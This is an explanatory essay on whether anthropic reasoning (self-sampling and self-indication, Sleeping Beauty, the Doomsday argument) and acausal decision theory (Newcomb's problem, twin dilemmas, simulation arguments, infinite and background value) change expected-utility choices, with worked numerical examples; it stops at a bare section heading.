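# Whether anthropic and acausal considerations change expected-utility decisions

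## How an expected-utility decision works, and which parts could change

Expected utility theory is the prevailing account of rational choice under uncertainty. A person who follows it considers the possible outcomes of each available action, multiplies the value of each outcome by its probability, adds up the products, and takes the action with the highest sum. The textbook case has one decision-maker, in one world, whose choice matters only through what it causes. Anthropic considerations relax the assumption of a single decision-maker. They concern a person's place among observers, including the possibility that several people or copies are having exactly the same experience. Acausal considerations relax the assumption about causes. They concern distant choices that tend to match a person's own because the choosers reason alike. Philosophers, economists and computer scientists disagree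 about whether these considerations should change what a person does. Some think the options keep the same ranking, while others would recalculate the expected utilities entirely.

### The sum and its inputs

In symbols, the expected utility of an action A is

EU(A) = Σ P(S if A) × U(A and S)

Here S ranges over the possible states of the world, P(S if A) is the probability of a state if the agent performs A, and U is a number for how good the outcome is by the agent's own standards. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* (2022) describes a lottery with a 50% chance of $100, a 20% chance of $200 and a 30% chance of $300. If every dollar adds the same utility, the sum is 50 + 40 + 90 = 180, so the lottery is better than a sure $170. If utility instead grows with the square root of money, each extra dollar adds less. The lottery's sum is then about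 13.02, against 13.04 for the sure $170, so the sure money is now better even though the probabilities are the same.

An expected-utility decision depends only on how the options rank, so doubling every option's expected utility, or adding ten to each, doesn't change the choice. An anthropic or acausal consideration therefore changes a decision only if it raises one option's expected utility relative to another's, which it could do through any of four inputs.

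The probabilities are the most obvious part that could change. An agent conditions them on what she has learned about the world, but she may also have learned something about who she is or what time it is, and it is hard to say how that should change her other beliefs.

Another part that could change is how the probability of each state depends on the action. Suppose a student reasons that he will either pass his exam or fail it, that studying is wasted effort in both cases, and that he should therefore not study. He ignores the fact that studying makes passing more likely. Everyone agrees that the probabilities have to depend on the action, but they disagree about whether this should be only through what the action causes or also through what it is evidence for, and hence about what counts as a result of choosing.

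U also depends on whose good it counts. Armstrong (2017), in *Anthropic decision theory for self-locating beliefs*, distinguishes agents who add up everyone's wellbeing, agents who average it, and selfish agents who don't care even about their own copies. One person with wellbeing 6 is a better outcome than two people with wellbeing 5 each by the average (6 against 5), but a worse one by the total (6 against 10). Totals and averages rank outcomes the same way when the number of people is fixed, so the choice between them doesn't affect most everyday decisions, but it can matter when people are copied. Selfish copies would all state their preferences in the same words ("everything to me"), but each would want the gain for itself.

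Finally, the agent has to decide which worlds to include in the sum. Ordinarily S ranges over the ways the one actual world might be, and each is weighted by the chance that the world is that way. If every computable world exists, the weights can no longer be chances of being actual, so the agent needs a measure, which gives each existing world a weight for how much it counts. Widening the sum can also leave the rule unable to rank some options. In the St. Petersburg game, a player tosses a coin until it lands heads and collects 2ⁿ units of utility if the first heads comes on toss n. Each possible length of the game contributes 1 to the sum (½ × 2, ¼ × 4 and so on), so the expected utility is infinite. Adding one unit to every payoff makes the game better however the coin falls, but the expected utility is still infinite, so the rule cannot rank the improved game above the original.

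### Self-locating evidence and Sleeping Beauty

Self-locating evidence is information about who, where or when you are within a world, beyond what the world is like. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Self-Locating Beliefs* (2022) illustrates it with a traveller who has a complete map of a city but doesn't know where to put the "you are here" arrow. David Lewis imagined two gods who know every fact about their world. One lives on the tallest mountain and throws down manna, the other lives on the coldest mountain and throws down thunderbolts, and neither knows which of the two he is. Lewis expected decision theory to need very little change to handle such beliefs, but they caused trouble for updating. Under conditionalization, the standard Bayesian rule for revising beliefs, a proposition that becomes certain stays certain forever, but someone who is certain that "it is not yet noon"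 should not remain certain of it as the day goes on.

Elga (2000), in *Self-locating belief and the Sleeping Beauty problem*, gave philosophers the case that they have argued over ever since. Researchers put Beauty to sleep and toss a fair coin. On heads they wake her once, on Monday. On tails they wake her on Monday and again on Tuesday, and in between they give her a drug that erases her memory of the Monday awakening. All the awakenings feel alike, and Beauty knows the whole arrangement in advance. When she wakes, how probable should she think it that the coin landed heads? (In a variant without amnesia, an "incubator" creates one person on heads and two people in identical rooms on tails. The structure is the same, with copies in place of days.)

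"Halfers" answer 1/2 because the coin is fair and Beauty, who knew all along that she would wake, learns nothing from waking. "Thirders" answer 1/3. One argument for this is that over many repetitions, a third of all awakenings would follow heads. Elga reaches the same answer without appealing to repetitions. If Beauty learned that the coin had landed tails, she would have no reason to think it was Monday rather than Tuesday, so tails-and-Monday and tails-and-Tuesday deserve equal credence. The researchers could also toss the coin after the Monday awakening, since they wake her on Monday either way. If Beauty then learned that it was Monday, she should give heads 1/2, because the coin is fair and nobody has tossed it yet. Heads-and-Monday and tails-and-Monday therefore deserve equal credence too. All three credences are equal and sum to 1, so each is 1/3.

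Two general principles lie behind these answers. Under the Self-Sampling Assumption (SSA), as Nick Bostrom's *The Doomsday Argument, Adam & Eve, UN++, and Quantum Joe* formulates it, observers should reason as if they were randomly drawn from their reference class, the set of actual observers they treat as the pool. Under the Self-Indication Assumption (SIA), they should reason as if they were randomly drawn from all possible observers, which favours worlds in proportion to how many observers in them have the same evidence as the agent. As LessWrong's *Self-Indication Assumption* points out, this draw is weighted by each observer's probability of existing, so an improbable world gains little unless it is very populous.

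The formulas are short. Let P(W) be the probability of a world W before any self-locating evidence, Y(W) the number of observers in W who have exactly your evidence, and R(W) the number in your reference class. Tristan Cook's *Anthropics* sets out the rules in much this way:

SIA: new probability of W ∝ P(W) × Y(W)

SSA: new probability of W ∝ P(W) × Y(W) / R(W)

The sign ∝ means "in proportion to", so the last step is to rescale the results so they sum to 1. The minimal reference class contains only observers with exactly your evidence, so R(W) equals Y(W). The fraction is then 1 in any world with at least one such observer and 0 in any world with none, which means that updating under this version of SSA only rules worlds out.

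For Beauty, each awakening counts as an observer. The last column below gives her credence in heads after she learns that it is Monday.

| Rule | Weight of heads | Weight of tails | Credence in heads | After learning it is Monday |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SIA | ½ × 1 | ½ × 2 | 1/3 | 1/2 |
| SSA, class of all her awakenings | ½ × 1/1 | ½ × 2/2 | 1/2 | 2/3 |
| SSA, minimal class | ½ × 1 | ½ × 1 | 1/2 | 1/2 |

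The 2/3 in the middle row is awkward for halfers. Under that rule, when Beauty learns that it is Monday, she should be two-thirds confident that a fair coin will land heads, even if it has not been tossed yet. The minimal class avoids this because an awakening with the evidence "it is Monday" occurs in both worlds and so favours neither. The drawback is that Beauty's credence ignores how the two tails awakenings divide between the days. Her only awakening after heads is on Monday, while just one of her two awakenings after tails is, yet learning that it is Monday does not change her credence.

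Beauty's credence under SSA also depends on who else is in the reference class. If the class includes N people outside the experiment, 1 in N + 1 observers has Beauty's evidence on heads and 2 in N + 2 have it on tails, so her credence in heads is (N + 2)/(3N + 4). This equals 1/2 with no outsiders, 3/7 with one, and about 0.35 with ten. With a trillion outsiders, a case mentioned on LessWrong, it is practically 1/3, the thirder's answer. There is no agreed principle for choosing the class. Bostrom provisionally includes all intelligent observers but concedes that this may be too broad. SIA avoids this problem because it gives the same answer for any class that includes everyone who shares your evidence.

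Whether Beauty should accept a bet depends on both her credence in heads and whether she treats the choice at her other awakening as tied to the present one. Armstrong observes that people with different credences can act identically because they also differ on whether the choices are tied.

### Causal, evidential and updateless choice

Newcomb's problem is the standard test case for the word "if". The philosopher Robert Nozick published it in 1969 and named it after the physicist William Newcomb. An agent faces a transparent box that holds $1,000 and an opaque box that holds either $1,000,000 or nothing. She may take only the opaque box ("one-boxing") or take both ("two-boxing"). A reliable predictor has already forecast her choice, and put the $1,000,000 in the opaque box only if it predicted one-boxing.

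| | Forecast: one-boxing | Forecast: two-boxing |
|---|---|---|
| Take one box | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Take both boxes | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

Under causal decision theory (CDT), an agent chooses the action whose causal effects have the highest expected utility. The agent's choice cannot change what is in the box, so the agent assigns the same probability p to the box being full under both actions. One-boxing then has an expected payoff of $1,000,000p and two-boxing has an expected payoff of $1,000,000p + $1,000, so two-boxing is better by $1,000 whatever p is.

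Evidential decision theory (EDT) is the rule of choosing the action with the highest expected utility conditional on choosing it. P(S if A) becomes the ordinary conditional probability of S given A, so the agent's own choice counts as evidence about the forecast. *Can CDT rationalise the ex ante optimal policy via modified anthropics?* (Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2024) works through an example in which the predictor is right 75% of the time. One-boxing is worth 0.75 × $1,000,000 = $750,000, and two-boxing is worth 0.25 × $1,000,000 + $1,000 = $251,000. With these prizes, EDT favours one-boxing whenever the predictor's accuracy is above 50.05%.

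The main argument for one-boxing is that one-boxers end up richer. Causal theorists agree that they do, but deny that this makes one-boxing rational. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory*, they argue that a good decision produces good outcomes, whereas one-boxing produces only a sign of a good outcome, and that Newcomb's problem happens to reward people for choosing irrationally. They can accept that it would be rational to cultivate a disposition to one-box before the prediction, and still hold that one-boxing is a mistake after it.

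An updateless agent chooses from that earlier standpoint, following the policy that is best by her prior without first conditioning on what she has observed. Tewolde, Oesterheld and colleagues (2023), in *The Computational Complexity of Single-Player Imperfect-Recall Games*, define a corresponding ex ante optimal strategy, which maximises expected utility as judged before the player enters the game. In Newcomb's problem, updateless choice agrees with EDT if the agent evaluates policies evidentially. If she evaluates them causally, the best policy depends on how early she chooses it. In an example from Cooper and colleagues, the predictor bases the forecast on the agent's DNA at birth, and a causal theorist choosing at any later time would still plan to take both boxes.

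EDT and updateless choice come apart when the agent has already received telling evidence. Soares and Fallenstein (2014), in *Toward Idealized Decision Theory*, describe an AI system that trades stocks and sees a 0.4% chance of a scandal that would cost it $150 million. An honest researcher who can predict the system perfectly finds out whether there is a scandal. The researcher then sends a message, explaining the whole procedure and asking for $100 million, in exactly two situations: there is no scandal and the system will pay, or there is a scandal and the system will refuse. Once the message has arrived, paying is proof of no scandal and a loss of $100 million, while refusing is proof of a scandal and a loss of $150 million. An EDT agent pays. Judged by the prior, a policy of paying loses 0.996 × 100 + 0.004 × 150 = $100.2 million on average, and a policy of refusing loses 0.004 × 150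 = $0.6 million. An updateless agent refuses. (So does a CDT agent, since paying cannot undo a scandal.)

That argument seems decisive, but it applies only to an agent who still has reason to use her prior. In *In defense of anthropically updating EDT*, DiGiovanni (2024) replies to arguments of this kind that an agent who made no commitment beforehand, and who now has her evidence, is choosing in the world she is in. On this view, the alternatives that seemed equally possible beforehand do not exist, and it is not obvious why she should keep making sacrifices for them.

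### What "acausal" means

CDT and EDT split the same way in a prisoner's dilemma between twins, which involves no predictor. Two players choose separately whether to cooperate or defect. Soares and Fallenstein use payoffs of 2 each if both cooperate and 1 each if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 3 and the cooperator 0. The twins are deterministic agents with identical reasoning and information, and both know this. A causal theorist assigns the twin a fixed probability p of cooperating, computes 2p for cooperating and 2p + 1 for defecting, and defects. An evidential theorist rules out the mixed outcomes because twins choose alike. She compares 2 for cooperating with 1 for defecting, and cooperates.

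Writers in this field call the link between the twins acausal dependence, meaning that their choices are connected by similar reasoning and not by one causing the other. Nothing passes between the rooms, and neither decision changes the past. Two calculators of the same make, given the same sum, will show the same answer however far apart they are, so a person who reads one display learns what is on the other. Unlike the calculators, each twin is also deciding what the answer will be, and people who defect against their twins and people who cooperate disagree about how much that difference should affect the choice.

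Correlation alone is a broader notion, since it need not involve any reasoning. If a coin of unknown bias lands heads, that is evidence that the next toss will too. In "medical" Newcomb problems, a hidden condition causes both an attractive behaviour and an illness. The behaviour is then evidence of the illness but does not cause it, and many people who would cooperate with a twin see no reason to avoid the behaviour.

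An evidential theorist can also cooperate with an imperfect twin. If the other player matches your choice with probability q, whichever choice you make, cooperating is worth 2q and defecting 3 − 2q, so an evidential theorist cooperates only if q is above 75%. At 90%, cooperating is worth 1.8 and defecting 1.2. This threshold is far higher than the 50.05% in Newcomb's problem because the gain from defecting is larger relative to the gain from the other player's cooperation, and other payoffs would change it.

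Self-locating uncertainty can also lead a causal theorist to one-box. The predictor may make its forecast by simulating the agent, and she may be unable to tell whether she is the simulation. If she is, her choice does cause the million to be there or not. Cooper and colleagues calculate that with even odds, one-boxing is better by 0.5 × $1,000,000 − 0.5 × $1,000 = $499,500 on purely causal grounds, assuming that the simulated agent cares what the real one wins. Their 75%-accurate predictor can work the same way, by tossing a coin, filling the box at random on heads, and running the simulation on tails. The agent then faces her decision once on heads and twice on tails, exactly as in the Sleeping Beauty problem. A halfer gives herself a 1/4 chance of being the simulation and a thirder gives herself 1/3. Either is enough for a causal theorist to one-box, because with these prizes the chance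 only needs to exceed 1 in 1,001.

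## The view that the ranking of options stays the same

On the most conservative view, an agent who learns that the universe is enormous, that it contains many copies of her, or that it is a computer simulation has no reason to choose differently. Two short derivations support this, one for everything she cannot affect and one for copies who do whatever she does.

### Distant events add the same amount to every option

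Suppose a donor can fund a rescue that has a 50% chance of saving ten lives, or a clinic that will certainly save four. She counts each life as one unit, so the rescue is worth 5 and the clinic 4. Distant events also contribute some amount B to the total value of the world, whichever she funds. Suppose too that her utility is linear in that total, meaning that an extra unit of value adds the same utility however much value there already is. Then

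EU(A) = Σ P(S if A) × (v(A and S) + B) = Σ P(S if A) × v(A and S) + B

where v is the value of what happens locally. B comes out of the sum because the probabilities add up to 1. If B is a trillion, the donor is comparing a trillion and five with a trillion and four, and the rescue is still better by 1. She doesn't need to know B. If she is unsure of it, her expectation of B takes its place, and this still cancels as long as it is the same under both options.

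Tarsney (2018), in *Exceeding Expectations*, splits payoffs in this way and gives the example of a young person choosing a fund for her retirement account. Her wealth at 65 will be the value of her shares in the fund plus the value of everything else she owns, which does not depend on the fund. The matching condition in population ethics is separability. Under the definition in *Non-Additive Axiologies in Large Worlds* (Tarsney and Thomas 2020), if a population Z will exist either way, then X together with Z is better than Y together with Z exactly when X is better than Y. Total utilitarianism, which adds up everyone's welfare, meets this condition.

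The derivation works best for a causal decision theorist, because she counts everything she cannot causally affect as part of B, including distant copies of herself who are certain to choose as she does. Tarsney and Thomas therefore assume causal decision theory and leave open what counts as background under rival theories. An evidential decision theorist cannot include her copies in B, because her own choice changes what she expects them to do.

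### Copies who act alike multiply every option

Suppose instead that N copies face the donor's decision, that all of them choose alike, and that each choice has the same local prospects. If N is the same whatever she does and whatever the world is like, then

EU(A) = Σ P(S if A) × N × v(A and S) = N × Σ P(S if A) × v(A and S)

With a thousand copies, the rescue is worth 5,000 and the clinic 4,000. The order is the same for any N above zero. The expectation of a sum is the sum of the expectations, so these values are the same whether the thousand rescues succeed and fail together or independently. Adding a fixed B to both options also leaves the order unchanged, so an evidential theorist and a causal theorist both fund the rescue.

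The gap between the options does grow, however, which matters to someone unsure which decision theory is right. *The Evidentialist's Wager*, by MacAskill, Vallinder and colleagues, describes a version of Newcomb's problem in which the transparent box holds one dose of a life-saving cure and the opaque box holds ten or none. With a perfect predictor, EDT favours taking one box by nine lives, and CDT favours taking both by one life. If a thousand copies face the problem, EDT's margin grows to 9,000 lives, while CDT's stays at one because CDT counts only the doses that the agent's own choice causally affects.

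Each theory still ranks the options as it did, but an agent who is unsure which theory is right may choose differently. Suppose she faces Newcomb's problem, is 95% confident in CDT, and weights each theory's margin by her confidence in it. If she has no copies, she takes both boxes, because the weighted margin is 0.95 for two boxes and 0.45 for one. With a thousand copies, the weighted margin for one box rises to 450, so she takes only one. MacAskill and colleagues argue for this kind of hedging, though they concede that it leads to a regress, since she should presumably also be unsure how to hedge.

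### "It all adds up to normality"

A looser argument for leaving decisions unchanged is called Egan's law, after the saying "it all adds up to normality" in Greg Egan's science fiction novel *Quarantine*. LessWrong's *Adding Up to Normality* applies it to explanations that add to our understanding without changing what we already know to be true. For example, relativity replaced Newton's physics, but a dropped object still accelerates at about 9.8 metres per second squared. LessWrong also applies the principle, more weakly, to ethics. A moral theory should explain why people shouldn't eat babies, and a theory that recommends eating them is mistaken.

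People mostly apply the saying to the many-worlds interpretation of quantum mechanics, in which every possible outcome of a quantum event happens in some branch of reality. *Ethics in Many Worlds*, an online essay, lists some worries that the saying is meant to dispel: that choosing wisely here might make another version of you choose unwisely, that you should perhaps play quantum Russian roulette for a small prize because you will only ever experience winning, and that human extinction might matter less if some branches are bound to escape it. The usual reply is that an outcome in nine-tenths of the branches calls for the same decision as an outcome with a 90% probability, because the branch weights replace the probabilities in the expected-utility sum and have the same values.

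The essay accepts most of this, but with the reservation that many-worlds seems to imply that far more minds will exist tomorrow than today. If each mind counts fully, 6 units for everyone tomorrow could be worth more than 10 units for everyone today, and N is no longer a common factor. Defenders of normality have to say that each mind counts for less as the branches multiply.

In *[SEQ RERUN] Living in Many Worlds*, a discussion of an essay by the LessWrong writer Eliezer Yudkowsky, commenters debate using the saying to test arguments. One infers that because many-worlds makes the same observable predictions as its rivals, any good argument for acting on many-worlds should also work if only one world exists. Another objects with an example that doesn't involve quantum mechanics. A stranger accelerates away from you until no signal can pass between you. He has someone you love with him, and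 you have someone he loves with you. Each of you can treat the other's loved one kindly, at a small sacrifice, or exploit them for a small gain, and each knows enough to predict what the other will do. If you disregard everything you can never observe, you will exploit his loved one, and if he predicts this, he has no reason to be kind to yours.

Egan's law also proves less than the people who cite it want. *Adding up to normality*, a critical post on the same site, considers a stick that looks bent in a glass of water. A true theory has to explain why the stick looks bent, even though the stick is straight. The rule that theories must fit past observations therefore can't establish that a particular theory preserves a particular belief (the post's example is belief in free will). The same seems true of the belief that a certain option is best, since nobody has observed that it is best. Egan's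 law is a good reason to recheck an argument with a bizarre conclusion, but only something like the two derivations can show that the ranking stays the same.

### Value inside a simulation

The derivations take the local values v for granted. The possibility that we live in a computer simulation might seem to threaten those values, since it is unclear why anyone should go to much trouble over people and things that are only data. The philosopher David Chalmers argues against this in his book *Reality+*. *Taking the simulation hypothesis seriously* (Chalmers 2024), a reply to critics, restates his conclusion that in a perfect simulation most of our beliefs are true and life can be roughly as good as life outside.

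His argument rests on structuralism. *The Simulation Hypothesis, Social Knowledge, and a Meaningful Life* (Helton 2023) explains this view using the example of a mug. On this view, a mug is anything that plays a certain causal role, such as holding liquid that someone can drink. Something in the simulation plays that role, so the simulation contains real mugs. By the same reasoning, it contains real hospitals and real medicine, and curing a patient there is worth about as much as we thought.

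That assumes the patient is conscious. Chalmers accepts that structuralism does not establish this, because an automaton could play the same outward role. He thinks simulated brains would probably be conscious, but he takes seriously the view that consciousness needs biology. Helton considers this a large gap, because for many people knowledge of other minds contributes far more to a meaningful life than knowledge of mugs and atoms. The gap is also large for a donor, because other people's welfare makes up most of the value in the donor's sum.

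Chalmers also concedes that a simulation might be tiny, covering one person in a room for a few minutes. He expects most simulated people to live in large simulations, which hold billions of people each. Even if there were a million tiny simulations for each large one, the large ones would still contain about a thousand times as many people. But if we are in a simulation, he allows at least a one-in-ten chance that it is a small one. He also suspects that any creator of our world is morally imperfect, and grants that this could reasonably make us worry more about the world ending suddenly.

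Both concessions matter for choice even if every simulated life has its full value. An option whose benefits arrive in thirty years loses more from the risk of a sudden end than one whose benefits arrive today. Chalmers makes a good case that a good outcome in a simulation is still good, but being in a simulation may change the probability of reaching that outcome and the number of copies who share in it. The further advice to act as if we were unsimulated therefore needs a separate argument.

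### Where the derivations fail

Between them, the two derivations need six conditions. Each example below breaks one of them and changes the result.

1. The number of copies is the same in every state. Suppose a coin toss creates one copy on heads and two on tails, and each copy can hold a ticket that pays 3 on heads or one that pays 2 on tails. For a single person the heads ticket is better (1.5 against 1), but summed over copies the tails ticket is better (2 against 1.5).

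2. Utility is linear in the total. If the donor's utility is the square root of total value, she prefers the clinic when there is no background (2 against 1.58). With a background of 100 she prefers the rescue (10.24 against 10.20).

3. Every option helps the same copies. An original has 999 simulated copies, and all of them can choose an investment that pays 12 to the original alone or a treat that pays 1 to each of them. The investment looks better to someone who ignores the copies (12 against 1), but the treat has the higher total (1,000 against 12).

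4. Correlated agents share the agent's values. In a Newcomb problem from MacAskill and colleagues, EDT favours one-boxing by $9,600 for charity, but an "evil twin" who chooses identically gives his winnings to an anti-charity that cancels the good dollar for dollar. His prizes are half the size, so the margin falls to $4,800; if they were twice the size, EDT would favour two-boxing by $9,600.

5. Nobody reacts to the choice. If there is a 20% chance that a simulator will add 10 units to the world because the donor picks the clinic, the clinic is worth 6 and overtakes the rescue. (Some argue that simulators' possible wishes cancel, which would restore the condition.)

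6. The total is finite. If the background already holds infinite value, adding 5 and adding 4 give the same infinite total, and the sum cannot rank the two options.

People who reject linearity may still rank options much as a linear view does. Average utilitarianism, for example, prefers one person with welfare 6 to two people with welfare 5 each. If we add one bystander with welfare 0, who exists either way, the averages become 3 and 3.33, so the pair is now better. Tarsney and Thomas prove that as this unaffected background population grows, average utilitarianism comes to agree with a view that adds up how far each person's welfare is above or below the background average. They also argue that the real background population is large. On very conservative assumptions, about 6.6 × 10¹⁷ mammals have lived in the past 66 million years, against about 7 × 10⁹ humans alive today. Averagists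 could refuse to count anyone outside their causal future, but Tarsney and Thomas construct a case in which two averagists who follow this rule, one choosing after the other, bring about a result that both consider worse than another they could have had.

Uncertainty about the background has a similar effect on people who dislike risk. Tarsney compares doing nothing with a gamble that is equally likely to save two lives or cause one death. A cautious person may refuse the gamble. But if she cares about the total value of the world, and her uncertainty about that total is wide enough and has thick enough tails, the gamble gives her a better chance than doing nothing of reaching any given total. The gamble then "stochastically dominates" doing nothing, and anyone who prefers larger totals should take it. *Stochastic Dominance Under Independent Noise* (2018) proves that some independent background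 has this effect whenever one option has the higher mean.

The background needn't be very uncertain. In one of Tarsney's examples, the agent is 95% sure that the background value lies within a range of 1,000 lives. Dominance requires her to accept a 50% risk of causing one death once the chance of saving two lives passes 25.2%, compared with 25% under expected value alone. The gap is larger for long shots. If the possible gain is 2,000 lives, expected value requires a chance of only 0.025%, but dominance requires about 0.3%. Correlated choices can also favour risk neutrality. In *Can an evidentialist be risk-averse?*, Wilkinson (2022) argues that EDT implies risk neutrality in moral decisions, given plausible assumptions about the world.

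An infinite total is a bigger problem, since a 90% chance of infinite value and a 1% chance of it have the same infinite expectation. The expectation can be infinite even when every possible outcome is finite, as in the St. Petersburg game. In the Pasadena game, the possible payoffs alternate between gains and losses and contribute 1, −½, ⅓, −¼ and so on to the expectation. Adding these terms in a different order can give any answer, so the game has no expected value.

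In *The Unexpected Value of the Future*, Wilkinson (2026) argues that the expected value of the real future may be undefined. In his model, isolated clusters of civilisation multiply and die out, the average life could be good or bad, and extreme totals stay too likely for the expectation to be defined. Saving a child today adds the same amount s to every possible total, as in the first derivation, but plain expected value theory cannot rank saving the child as better. Wilkinson shows that a stronger extension of the theory can. Stochastic dominance also gives the right answer, because adding s to every outcome raises the chance of reaching any given total.

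## The view that evidence about who you are changes the probabilities

The welfare of people too far away for you to affect cancels out when you compare your options, but the number of such people may still affect how probable you should think each theory is. If many people would have exactly your experiences under one theory and few would under another, having those experiences may be evidence for the first theory. Many philosophers who accept this use SSA or SIA to work out how probable each world is, and then maximise expected utility as usual.

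In *A Stranger Priority*, a doctoral thesis in philosophy, Carlsmith (2022) uses a simple case to show why the probabilities need to change. God tosses a fair coin and creates ten people in separate rooms. On heads, one of them gets a red jacket and nine get blue jackets. On tails, all ten get red jackets. You see that your jacket is red. You were certain to get a red jacket on tails but had only a one in ten chance on heads, so your credence in heads should fall from 1/2 to 1/11, and both rules give this answer. You should therefore turn down a ticket that costs 1 and pays 5 on heads, because its expected value is about 0.45, not the 2.5 it would have if your credence were still 1/2.

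SSA and SIA part ways when the number of people differs between worlds.

### Bostrom's case for SSA

The philosopher Nick Bostrom defends SSA with a series of thought experiments. The first, in *Thought Experiments Supporting the Self-Sampling Assumption*, describes a dungeon with a hundred cells, ninety of them blue on the outside and ten red. A prisoner who cannot see the outside of her cell should be 90% confident that it is blue. If the prisoners all settled on some other probability, a bookmaker could offer them bets on which they were certain to lose money as a group.

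Bostrom then extends the principle to people who live at different times, using an example from the philosopher John Leslie. Three people receive an emerald in one century, and five thousand receive one in a later century. If you have an emerald and don't know which century it is, you should bet on the later one. In another of Leslie's examples, an experimenter raises three people of one sex and five thousand of the other. A woman in the experiment should conclude that the large group is almost certainly female. She would be wrong to object that her genes would have made her female whichever group was larger.

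The last step is the incubator version of Sleeping Beauty, in which the number of people varies. This time the first man has a black beard, any second man has a white beard, and they wake in the dark. When the lights come on and a man sees that his beard is black, his credence under SSA that he is the only one rises from 1/2 to 2/3, just as Beauty's credence in heads does when she learns that it is Monday. Bostrom argues that it has to rise because a white beard would have proved that there were two men, so a black beard must be at least some evidence against there being two.

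Bostrom also thinks that science needs something like SSA. *The Self-Sampling Assumption in Science* points out that in a large enough universe, each possible observation will be made by someone, because a few "freak" observers will form by chance out of heat or radiation. Almost any theory of such a universe therefore predicts that someone will see what we see. To test these theories against each other, we have to ask what fraction of observers would see it under each theory.

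Under SIA, the bearded man should start at 1/3, like Beauty, and rise to 1/2. Bostrom rejects the starting point. In *Invalid Objections Against the Doomsday Argument*, he imagines a messenger who picks a possible person at random, checks whether that person exists, and reports back to an angel. The angel learns something from a "yes" because the answer could have been "no", whereas you could never have learned that you don't exist.

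### Carlsmith's case for SIA

Carlsmith thinks you learn something from existing. He pictures God drawing people from a hat that contains every possible person with your evidence. God draws as many people as the world requires, so you are more likely to be drawn if the world requires more. Carlsmith admits that the metaphysics of the hat is suspicious, and he rests his case mostly on how the two rules handle examples.

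In one thought experiment, God creates ten people in the dark, one with a red jacket and nine with blue jackets. An hour later God tosses a coin, kills the people in blue on heads and the person in red on tails, and then rings a bell, which you hear. Both rules give a 10% chance that your jacket is red. If God instead creates only the person in red on heads and only the nine people in blue on tails, SIA still gives 10%, but SSA gives 50%. Carlsmith cannot see why it should matter whether the other people died or never existed.

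He makes a similar point about Sleeping Beauty with an argument from the philosopher Cian Dorr. Suppose the researchers wake Beauty on both days however the coin lands, and ring a bell an hour later only if it is Tuesday and the coin landed heads. Before the hour is up, she should give each of the four combinations of day and coin result a probability of 1/4. If she then hears no bell, she should rule out heads-and-Tuesday, which leaves heads at 1/3. In the original case, the researchers let her sleep through that Tuesday instead of waking her and ringing a bell. Under SSA (with all her awakenings as the reference class), this change moves her probability for heads from 1/3 to 1/2, which is hard to believe.

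Another advantage, for Carlsmith, is that SIA needs no reference class, so nobody has to decide which other creatures you "could have been".

### The Doomsday argument

The physicist Brandon Carter thought of the Doomsday argument first but did not publish it. Leslie was the first to set it out clearly in print, in 1989. Bostrom's *The Doomsday Argument* introduces it with two urns. One holds ten numbered balls, the other holds a million, and you don't know which is which. You pick an urn at random and draw ball number 7. The chance of drawing that ball was one in ten for the small urn and one in a million for the large one, so you should be 99.999% sure that you have the small urn.

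The argument treats your place in the order of human births like the number on the ball. About 60 billion people were born before you. Suppose that the total number of humans who will ever live is either 200 billion or 200 trillion, and that the ordinary evidence about war, disease and asteroids gives the small total a probability of 5%. Under SSA, with all humans as the reference class, your chance of having any particular birth rank is 1 in 200 billion if the total is small and 1 in 200 trillion if it is large. Your rank therefore favours the small total by a factor of 1,000:

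(0.05 × 1,000) / (0.05 × 1,000 + 0.95 × 1) = 50 / 50.95 ≈ 98%

Suppose a donor can fund either a project worth 100 units if humanity has a long future and nothing otherwise, or immediate aid worth 10 units in both cases.

| Rule | Probability of the small total | Long-term project | Immediate aid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary evidence only | 5% | 95 | 10 |
| SSA, class of all humans | 98.1% | 1.9 | 10 |
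| SIA | 5% | 95 | 10 |

Under SSA, the long-term project loses about 98% of its expected value and would have to yield more than 536 units to compete with the aid.

The argument has different implications for work that makes a long future more likely. Leslie thinks it should make us take more care to avoid extinction, and the numbers partly support him. Suppose a programme cuts the ordinary risk from 5% to 4%, and a donor calculates the risk conditional on her funding it. Under SSA the risk falls only from 98.1% to 97.7%, about half the percentage-point gain on ordinary evidence. But if a programme could cut the ordinary risk from 5% to 0.1%, SSA would put the remaining risk at 50%, a gain of 48 points compared with 4.9 on ordinary evidence.

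The astrophysicist Richard Gott published a cruder version of the argument in 1993. He reasoned that if you come across something at a random moment in its history, there is a 95% chance that its future will last between 1/39 and 39 times as long as its past. Applied to human births, this gives between 1.5 billion and 2.3 trillion more people. Bostrom objects that Gott ignores everything else we know. For example, a terrorist who is about to blow up Stonehenge should not use its age to predict how long it will last. Leslie's version avoids this mistake because it starts from the ordinary evidence.

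Several popular objections to Leslie's version are weak. One is that an early human who used the argument would have been badly wrong. Bostrom replies that if all humans guess that they are not among the first tenth ever to live, 90% of them will be right. Another objection, which the philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz calls the most obvious problem, is that the two totals are not the only possibilities. Adding more possibilities changes the answer, but the argument still shifts probability from larger totals to smaller ones. The critics Kevin Korb and Jonathan Oliver proposed spreading the probability evenly over totals up to about two trillion, and Bostrom points out that even then the expected total falls by more than 40%.

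Other civilisations make more of a difference. Suppose you know that the universe contains a million species that reach 200 billion members and a million that reach 200 trillion, and that they all belong in your reference class. Nearly everyone belongs to a large species, so the fact that you are human is evidence that humanity is large. Bostrom shows that this exactly offsets the evidence from your early birth, so the probability returns to 5%. This works only if you know the proportion of large species. If you don't, your early birth suggests that small species are more common than you thought.

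SIA restores the small total's 5% probability without any aliens. Before you consider your birth rank, SIA raises the odds of the large total by a factor of 1,000, because it contains 1,000 times as many people you might be. The small total's probability drops to about 0.005%. Taking your birth rank into account then shifts the odds back by the same factor. Bostrom thinks this cancellation is perhaps the strongest point in SIA's favour, but objects that adopting SIA for that reason begs the question. Carlsmith replies that describing the result as a cancellation makes SIA look like one wild adjustment that happens to undo another. Exactly one person has your birth rank whichever total is right, so if you count only people with your evidence, the probabilities need no adjustment.

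SIA also supports a pessimistic argument, though. We see no sign of civilisations that have spread through space. Perhaps life almost never reaches our stage, or perhaps it often does but nearly always destroys itself or stops short of spreading. SIA raises the probability of the second explanation because that explanation implies more observers in our position. This would again lower the value of projects that need a long future.

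### The Presumptuous Philosopher

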